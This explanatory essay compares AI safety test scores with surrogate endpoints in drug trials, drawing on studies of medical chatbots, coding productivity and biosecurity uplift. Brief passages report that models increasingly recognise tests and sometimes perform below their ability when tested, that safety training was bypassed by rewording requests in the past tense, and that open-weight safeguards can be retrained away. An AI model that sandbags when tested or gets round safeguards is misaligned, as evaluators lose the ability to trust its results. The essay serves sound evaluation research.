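Companies and governments use test scores to help decide whether to release AI models, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The EU's AI Act lists benchmarks as one indicator of whether a model poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developers of models that do. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measurement to Meaning* that using benchmarks this way may create a false sense of security if they do not capture the risk.

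How closely such a score resembles a surrogate endpoint depends on what it is supposed to show.

### Treatment, surrogate, outcome and patient

Schultzberg sets out the comparison most precisely. The treatment is a change to an AI system, such as a new model, a reworded instruction or a different way of searching for information. The surrogate is the test score, and the outcome is what happens when people use the system. In his running example, a company uses an AI agent to answer customers. The test measures whether the agent's replies resolve problems correctly under company policy. The outcome is whether the customer's problem is solved, with no handover to a human and no further contact within seven days.

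Drug trials compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and test scores need a comparison too. Refusing 95 percent of dangerous requests is an improvement if the previous model refused 80 percent, but a decline if it refused 99 percent. An entirely new model may be compared with the AI systems and other technologies people already have. Bengio and colleagues call the danger a model adds to what already exists its marginal risk, and warn that small increases can add up over many releases.

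The patient has no exact counterpart in AI. In a drug trial, the same person takes the drug, has the blood test, and gets better or worse. An AI developer tests the model's answers, but the outcome happens to users and other people who had no part in the test. Schultzberg points out that researchers therefore have no natural way to check Prentice's conditions, which require both measurements on the same person. They can still study trial-level surrogacy, which only requires knowing how much each of many changes affected the score and the outcome.

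Developers usually validate a benchmark by checking that its automated grader agrees with human graders, or that it ranks models in the same order as people do. Neither check shows that a change that raises the score also improves the outcome the score stands in for. In medicine, checking the grader would count as analytical validation, which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines as establishing a test's technical performance but not its usefulness.

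### Safeguard tests and danger tests

Developers use AI tests for two different purposes, and only one of them closely matches the use of a surrogate endpoint.

| | Drug trial | Safeguard test | Danger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers judge | A drug | A safeguard, such as training to refuse certain requests | A model's abilities |
| What they measure | Blood pressure, for example | How often the model gives harmful answers | Whether the model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack |
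| What they want to know | Does the drug prevent strokes? | Does the safeguard reduce harm? | Could someone do serious harm with the model? |
| Closest medical term | Surrogate endpoint | Surrogate endpoint | Risk marker or toxicity screen |
| The costly error | Overstating the benefit | Overstating the benefit | Understating the risk |

Developers add a safeguard to an AI system to reduce harm, much as doctors prescribe a treatment to improve health. If the rate of harmful answers on a test falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, developers expect people to come to less harm, just as doctors expect lower blood pressure to mean fewer strokes. Either expectation may be wrong, because harm may arise in ways the measure does not cover or the intervention may have side effects.

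A test for dangerous abilities is closer to what the working group calls a risk biomarker, a sign that a person who is not yet ill may develop a disease. It also resembles a safety biomarker, which indicates toxicity. The official definition of a surrogate endpoint covers harm as well as benefit. But a dangerous ability leads to harm only if somebody uses it and the safeguards fail, so measuring the ability alone gives a poor estimate of the harm.

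*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous abilities, explains why developers need both kinds of test. Measuring only what a model knows overstates the risk, because the model may refuse to share it, while measuring only refusals understates the risk, because a model that refuses most requests may give usable instructions in the few it answers. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. When a danger test gives a worrying result like this, the decision to release depends on evidence that the safeguards work.

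On a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is good news, and the serious mistake is to believe a score that is too low. Testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out the ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which one company acknowledges that others may put far more effort into bringing out such abilities than it does. The company therefore sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. The assessment still gave the company only 50 percent for justifying that its methods were thorough enough.

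Careless testing also has opposite effects in the two settings. A poorly run drug trial usually makes the drug's benefit harder to detect, so the company may not get approval. A poorly run test for dangerous abilities tends to miss them, which makes the model easier to release. The best precedent for these tests is therefore the FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs and heart risk, under which a company with too little data could not pass.

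### How much is a clean result worth?

A test that finds no harmful answers can be good evidence of safety if the harm would otherwise be common. Kaur (2026) works out how good in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at a worrying rate $p$ or at a lower, acceptable rate $rp$. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model has the worrying rate shrink by the factor

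$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is half the worrying one. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean result on all 520 prompts reduces the odds that the system has that rate, rather than the acceptable one, to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result reduces the odds by only 23 percent. Reducing them to a tenth takes 458 prompts at a worrying rate of 1 in 100, about 4,600 at 1 in 1,000, and about 4.6 million at 1 in a million.

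Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare catastrophes. The early trials of diabetes drugs had the same problem with heart attacks.

A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Suppose a skilled attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack is then as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark at the 1 in 1,000 rate. But an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however often it succeeds.

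### From the idea of safety to a number

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes a typical benchmark score as a "proxy of a proxy". Researchers turn a broad idea, such as safety, into a set of scenarios or prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Blood pressure is also a proxy, but it is a physical quantity that doctors can measure in any patient. A refusal rate depends on which requests the researchers chose and what they counted as a refusal.

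Each step can lose something important. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81 percent) test only for known risks, using triggers that the researchers chose in advance. Another 33 test for new forms of risks that researchers already expect, and two test for entirely unforeseen risks. In 143 benchmarks (68 percent), the model answers a single message, although real users can return to a subject over a long conversation.

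The final score often doesn't show how serious the failures are. In 166 benchmarks (79 percent), the main result is the share of answers that pass or fail, so an insult may count as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify the distinction. 79 benchmarks (38 percent) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative rather than exact, but small errors would not change the overall pattern.

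Even an accurate failure rate can't indicate how much harm to expect without information about how people use the model. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, these topics made up about 0.05 and 0.14 percent of requests. If the model refused real requests as often as test requests, it would answer about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful or toxic ones in every million requests overall. Answers to hateful or toxic requests would be about six times as common, even though the two refusal rates are similar. These counts still don't measure harm, because one answer about self-harm could do more damage than many insults.

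Estimating the damage from a model's answers takes further steps. In another illustration, the researchers estimated a chatbot company's legal liability for copyright infringement. They multiplied a benchmark failure rate of 0.6 percent by the share of queries that might trigger such a failure (1 percent) and the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2 percent). Multiplying that by 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591 gives roughly $10,000 a year. Only the failure rate came from the benchmark, and the other four numbers are rough estimates.

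Two models with the same score can also do very different amounts of harm. When Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to teenagers who describe a suicide attempt, 12.5 percent of replies from both OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 fell short of the standard. They estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as large, mainly because many more teenagers use it. That estimate depends on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such help. A small risk also matters more in a drug that millions take, but drug regulators can usually start from a measured risk per patient.

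### AI counterparts of the drug failures

The three best-known drug failures correspond to different ways in which an AI test could mislead.

| Drug case | What happened | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Encainide and flecainide | The surrogate improved, but more patients died | A safeguard improves the safety score but leaves people worse off, for example because users who are refused help turn to a more dangerous source |
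| Rosiglitazone | Lower glucose predicted less damage to small blood vessels, but did not reveal heart failure | A model does well on the usual benchmarks but gives more unsafe advice of a kind they do not measure |
| Aducanumab | The drug cleared amyloid, but any benefit to patients was small | A filter blocks more of the test prompts, but determined users reword their requests, so harm hardly falls |

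The rosiglitazone pattern has the clearest support. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the difference.

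Some evidence also supports the aducanumab pattern. Researchers have bypassed models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. This shows how a safeguard could do well on a fixed set of prompts and fail in use, but it doesn't measure how much harm the safeguard prevents overall. The example for encainide and flecainide is hypothetical. To find a real one, researchers would have to compare what happens to people with and without the safeguard, as CAST did with the drugs.

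*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent. It uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient measure as valid without evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the gap between test results and safety a plausible pattern, but not yet an established law.

### Do the conditions for drug approval hold for AI?

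*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks whether a government could approve AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. It lists the conditions that make drug approval workable, including a clearly defined product, harms that researchers know how to measure, and testing that the regulator can observe.

The FDA approves a particular molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients who all took the same drug. But an AI model can change after release, when its developer trains it further or other companies adapt it or connect it to new tools. It is then unclear when a changed model counts as a new product, and whether evidence about the old version still applies. The developer can partly solve this by giving each version a fixed label and repeating the tests after every change, but it cannot retest versions that others have modified without its knowledge.

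Drug researchers also have a good idea of which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a common danger, and they have established ways to measure it and estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can imagine all the important risks of the most advanced AI models, let alone assign probabilities to them. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says that drug regulators can test a drug against an agreed endpoint, whereas makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test.

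This difference is smaller than it appears. The deaths in CAST surprised cardiologists, and the FDA did not ask for proof that new diabetes drugs were safe for the heart until earlier ones had raised concerns. AI developers could also make narrower claims, such as that a model gives safe advice to teenagers in distress. Researchers could test that claim, although it would not cover the model's other uses.

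Regulators have a much harder time observing AI testing than drug testing. A US drug company has to register an experimental drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and the FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. Drug companies also have a reason to cooperate, because their future profits depend on the FDA approving their next products. AI developers largely choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where US agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. Regulators might be able to detect the largest AI training runs because they use so much computing power. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few governments have begun to legally require some safety practices, but most remain voluntary.

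Carpenter and Ezell consider the most serious obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing testing rules and limits on development, and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval for AI is impossible. The US drug law of 1906 let the government act only after a drug was on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. A new law could similarly make AI testing more visible, but it could not by itself supply a test that predicts catastrophes.

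### Where AI models are unlike drugs

A developer can train a model towards a test. Salaudeen and colleagues compare this to "teaching to the test" in schools, where scores rise without a real improvement in ability. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that developers can often reach goals defined by benchmarks through sustained optimisation. A score may therefore stop predicting outcomes once developers start aiming for it. Drug companies also select compounds that improve a surrogate, but they cannot keep adjusting the molecule to improve the result once a trial starts. New, secret test questions help if they differ enough from the ones developers have trained on.

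Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that in some experiments models have performed below their ability when tested. By contrast, the amount of amyloid on a brain scan does not depend on whether the patient is in a trial. In the aducanumab trials, the closest parallel, patients could guess their treatment, but that could have influenced only the ratings of their symptoms.

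This problem biases danger tests and safeguard tests in the same direction, making a model look safer than it is. More prompts would not solve it. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, thousands of clean answers all reflect that same behaviour and add little evidence. Yu and colleagues recommend drawing prompts from real conversations, which makes a test harder to tell from ordinary use but may leave out rare dangerous requests.

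Some users are hostile, and an average score is a poor guide to what they can achieve. If an attack works in 1 percent of independent attempts, a hundred attempts have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The nearest medical parallel is drug resistance. HIV can evolve to escape a drug, but unlike attackers, it does not deliberately look for weaknesses or share them. Testers can partly reproduce the threat from hostile users by red-teaming, or deliberately searching for ways to make a model fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that red-teaming reveals worst-case behaviour, but does not show what typical users will experience. Finding no failures is also weak evidence of safety if the red team had little time or limited access to the model.

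AI can harm people who never use it. A patient who takes a drug bears most of its risks and may benefit from it, and a doctor usually weighs the two. But when someone uses AI to make a sexual image of another person without consent, the victim gets no benefit. The AI Now Institute says that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people who may not know about it. A study that follows only users would miss these harms. The company that makes the AI may also have less reason to prevent them, because they fall partly on others. Vaccines and other biological products can also put people who don't take them at risk, but specialists in infectious disease know many of the warning signs.

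A regulator can stop the sale of a harmful drug, and patients will eventually run out of it, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). Private copies remain after websites remove the model, and malicious users can retrain them to undo the safeguards. A safeguard score from before release may therefore be weak evidence about the versions people later use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing such models before release for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm.

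A model can be easier to withdraw than a drug if its developer keeps the weights private. The developer can correct the model or switch it off for everyone at once, whereas a drug regulator has to reach doctors, pharmacies and patients. But a private model can be dangerous even before release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that an unapproved drug can usually sit on a shelf with little risk that someone will take and use it, whereas thieves could copy an unreleased model. Open-weight models have the scientific advantage that outside researchers can keep testing exactly the same version.

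### What is easier with AI

AI tests are easier to repeat than drug trials. A developer can run the same prompts on every version of a model, with and without a safeguard, and measure even a small change in the score precisely. Recruiting patients for CAST alone took nearly two years. If researchers find a flaw in an AI test, they can correct it and retest any earlier versions that are still available. Drug researchers can seldom go back to patients from an old trial and measure something new.

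Companies can also record how people use their systems and run randomised experiments (A/B tests), in which some users get the new version and the rest get the old one. These experiments could provide the many pairs of effects that trial-level surrogacy requires. Schultzberg's support-agent example assumes a company with records of 200 past changes, whereas Ren and colleagues had 23 trials for amyloid, which had taken drug companies many years to run.

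However, companies often measure engagement, revenue or whether a customer's problem was solved, which may be only weakly related to harm. A long conversation could mean the chatbot is helping someone, or that the person has become dependent on it. If a company uses such a measure to confirm a safety score, it is checking one surrogate against another, as many confirmatory trials of cancer drugs do.

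Logs also end when the conversation does, so they do not show whether a user followed bad medical advice or whether a scam succeeded. A developer has no logs from copies of a model running on other people's computers. Researchers could follow up with users who agree to take part, which would work best for harms that are fairly common and appear soon. No company could responsibly test for a rare catastrophe by releasing a dangerous model to half its users and waiting to see what happens.

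## Do AI test scores predict what happens when people use the system?

An AI model can name the right illness almost every time on a test and still be of little use to the people who consult it. Bean, Payne and colleagues showed this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) with an outcome study, which measures what happens when people use a system. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in a short scenario, name the conditions that might explain them, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and decided the correct answers.

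The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which by a rough calculation means a success rate of up to 48 percent. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group.

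The transcripts show that much of the information went missing in the conversation:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Users often left out symptoms, and 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with an incomplete description. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the signs of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

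More information was lost when users chose their answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their answers, 39 percent were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on these questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users succeeded, and overall the two results were largely uncorrelated. The researchers then replaced the participants with a second AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real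 people. Their success on a given scenario did not predict how often real people would name a relevant condition, and it only weakly predicted whether real people would choose the right action.

The participants were pretending to be ill. Someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The study also measured answers, not health, so its outcome is itself a stand-in for what matters to patients.

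### Why the medical scores did not carry over

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap comes from unstated assumptions about how people use a model. They distinguish task assumptions, which concern the conversation, from outcome assumptions, which concern what happens afterwards. A benchmark may assume that the model receives a complete description in a single message, and a developer can test this task assumption by collecting real conversations. Testing an outcome assumption, such as that the user follows the advice, requires data on people's decisions or health.

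They used data from Bean and colleagues' study to estimate how much each kind contributed:

| Conditions | Success in naming a relevant condition | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, model answers alone | 95% | |
| Patients' own words, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' own words, whole conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The user's final answer | 34% | 30 points |

On this estimate, a better benchmark could reveal about half the gap by using messages from real patients and longer conversations. The other half appears only when people decide what to believe. Raman and colleagues regard the figures as a rough guide because they come from one study and the sizes of the first two drops depend on the order of the steps. The model's answers also contribute to the last 30-point drop, because a layperson who is offered two possibilities, usually with at least one wrong, faces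 a hard choice. A better-designed model might make that choice easier.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that part of the problem starts even earlier, when patients describe what is wrong. They may be vague, play it down or misunderstand what kind of problem they have, whereas a benchmark case is already in usable form. Doctors clarify patients' accounts by asking questions, and a test that supplies all the facts doesn't measure whether a model can do the same.

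The gap also appears when doctors use AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors using a language model made only slightly better diagnoses than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

Raman and colleagues describe two more examples. In 2024 Hager and colleagues found that models did up to 15 percent worse on records of real patients than on licensing exams, even though no user was involved. In 2026 Abaluck and colleagues studied AI assistance for health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The assistance led the workers to rethink their tests and diagnoses, and they liked the notes it helped them write. But they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them, so their approval failed as a surrogate for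 better care. Raman and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit of chatbots and medical misinformation by Tiller and colleagues, but an audit of answers doesn't measure what readers do with them.

### Software: faster coding, fewer finished products

Raman and colleagues think coding is different because developers can run code in an isolated environment that closely resembles real use. That holds for checking whether a piece of code works, but less so for measuring whether AI helps people produce software.

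METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor Pro, and they took 19 percent longer than when it wasn't. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's abstract.

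METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
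| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but METR considers them unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to join. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial so missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more developers from joining. It also could not measure time well when a developer ran several AI agents at once. Makena's makers faced a similar recruitment problem with American women who could already get the drug.

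METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates. It does not simply rely on developers' own estimates of time saved, because its first trial showed that these can be badly wrong.

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is no longer a good measure even of coding. It gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on its solutions. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 the benchmark had lost its value. Models had been trained on some of the problems, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a test accepts only one solution, a model that remembers it will pass, while a model that works out a different correct one will fail. Further gains among high-scoring models may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

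*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, using data on more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. But developers started only 50 percent more projects and made only 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan.

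Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and anything well below 1 means that they are poor replacements. As a simple illustration, suppose a release depends equally on coding $C$ and on other human work $H$. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

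$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If coding becomes 2.8 times as productive (an increase of 180 percent) and nothing else changes, output rises by only 24 percent. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a large gain at one stage can produce only a modest gain in final output.

This study shows how a measure taken early in the process can exaggerate the final result, much as progression-free survival exaggerates a cancer drug's effect on survival. It does not test whether benchmarks predict releases, because commits are not a benchmark score. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they were becoming busier. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. The new apps may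 still be useful, because people have limited time for apps and may have switched to better ones.

### Biology: expert scores and novices in a laboratory

The worry about misuse is that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, and written tests gave reason for concern. Luca Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

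Righetti was also a senior author of the largest public trial of what novices can do with such a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks relevant to biosecurity. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

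Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

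AI may still have helped somewhat. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore better evidence that the forecasts were too high than that AI was useless.

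Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks exaggerate how much AI models help, partly because experts write the questions. Unlike an expert, a novice often doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

Laboratory success is itself only a surrogate for the harm people fear, since an attacker would also need materials, equipment and the intention to cause harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is a judgement, but it indicates how much the forecasters thought would still depend on other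 factors.

### Where scores and results agreed

AI test scores predict people's results better when the task people do resembles the test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 people with no background in biology worked on eight benchmarks, some of which involved answering questions and others writing code. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The models included o3, which participants in the laboratory trial could also use. So a high AI test score predicted that novices would do well on written biology tasks, but not that they would finish the work in a laboratory.

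Two trials suggest that more capable models help people more. A 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts found no significant benefit from Claude 3. A later trial found that people performed 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model of the same generation. The trials had different designs, so comparing Opus 4 with Sonnet 4, which were tested in the same trial, is more informative than comparing either with Claude 3.

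The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported better laboratory results than Hong and colleagues did. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a dangerous procedure as those using only the internet. The institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

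The institute's findings conflict less with the American trial than they first appear to. Writing a workable plan is closer to what benchmarks test than carrying one out. Hong and colleagues also compared novices with and without AI, whereas finding that novices can succeed with AI doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it. Still, the institute's findings are a reason not to treat one trial with nine successes as conclusive.

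### Do the results apply to newer models?

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and published in February 2026. By then, many people had moved on to newer models. Four leading models came out during the biology trial. Righetti notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, whereas the trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. It cost $1.9 million, but he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

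Results from old trials may be poor estimates for current models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts of the biology trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so novices were not held back only by a lack of manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find a larger effect. The 5.2 percent figure is therefore not safe evidence that today's models pose little risk, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

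The medical gap between test scores and users' results might also shrink. A model that asks about missing symptoms and explains its answer clearly could fix much of what went wrong in 2024. But Bean and colleagues point out that a higher test score alone does not show that this has happened. The gap would grow if models did better on the exam but users did not benefit.

Users may also improve, although the evidence for this is thin. In the biology trial, people with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day for eight weeks, after four hours of training. On the one task with enough successes to examine, those who used AI more did no better, and participants became somewhat less confident that it was useful. Forty percent never uploaded an image, so they may have missed some of what the models could do. METR's returning developers were slower with AI at first and apparently faster later, but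 by then they had both better tools and more practice, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

A score can also understate what people will achieve with a model. A benchmark usually tests a model as it is on release day, but Righetti notes that other companies may take months to build tools that make it more useful. Trials that end before those tools are available have the same weakness.

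Researchers can make trials faster by narrowing the question. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had AI, METR did not have to persuade anyone to work without it. But the pilot covered only one task and did not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

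A quick trial can also be too small to support a decision. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes a trial in which novices planned dangerous biological work on paper. Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3, and concluded that neither gave novices material help. The report urges caution because there were few participants and one extreme result, but these are also reasons to doubt the reassuring conclusion. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

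## Can an AI evaluation be validated the way a surrogate is?

A company can validate a test score much as statisticians validate a surrogate, if it has measured what happened to users after many similar changes. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, shows how such a company could then release some changes on test scores alone. His method suits common outcomes that companies already record, such as whether a customer's problem gets solved. It does not work for catastrophes, because developers have no series of past catastrophes to compare with their scores.

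### Why agreement with human graders is not enough

Schultzberg distinguishes four things people may mean when they call a test valid, according to what researchers compare. The examples here involve an AI agent that answers customers.

| Level | What researchers compare | What they would need to find |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single replies | The automated grader and human graders agree on which replies are correct |
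| Cross-system | Whole models | The test ranks models in the same order as people do |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | A user's score accounts for the whole effect of the change on that user (the Prentice criteria) |
| Trial | Changes to the system | Across many past changes, the gain in score predicts the gain in solved problems |

Suppose a new version of the agent writes more detailed replies. Human graders prefer them, and the automated grader's ratings always match theirs. But customers find the replies too long, stop reading and contact the company again. The score has gone up, but the agent has not solved more problems. Hiring more human graders would not reveal this, because they judge the replies and not what customers do next.

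Even a test that ranks models correctly may be useless for predicting the effect of a small change in the agent's instructions, because the models on a leaderboard often differ greatly in ability. To decide whether to release that change, the company needs trial-level surrogacy.

### Ship, test or kill

The company first decides how much risk it will accept, say 10 percent. It then measures how much a change alters the test score and chooses one of three actions:

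- Ship the change if there is at most a 10 percent chance that it fails to improve the outcome.
- Kill the change if there is at most a 10 percent chance that it would improve the outcome.
- Otherwise, run a live A/B test.

To estimate these chances, the company looks at its past changes. Each one gives a gain or loss in both score and outcome, like one dot on the graph of drug trials. Both measurements contain chance errors, which make the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's invented example, the true R-squared is 0.6. Real differences between changes account for 80 percent of the variation in measured score gains and 50 percent of the variation in measured outcome gains, and the rest is noise. The company would calculate an R-squared of only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and might discard a useful test. Because the company knows roughly how precise each measurement was, it can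 correct for this by subtracting the noise.

If the effects follow a normal distribution, the company should ship a change when the gain in score is at least

$$s^* = \mu_S + \left(z\sqrt{v} - \mu_Y\right)\frac{A}{\Omega_{SY}}$$

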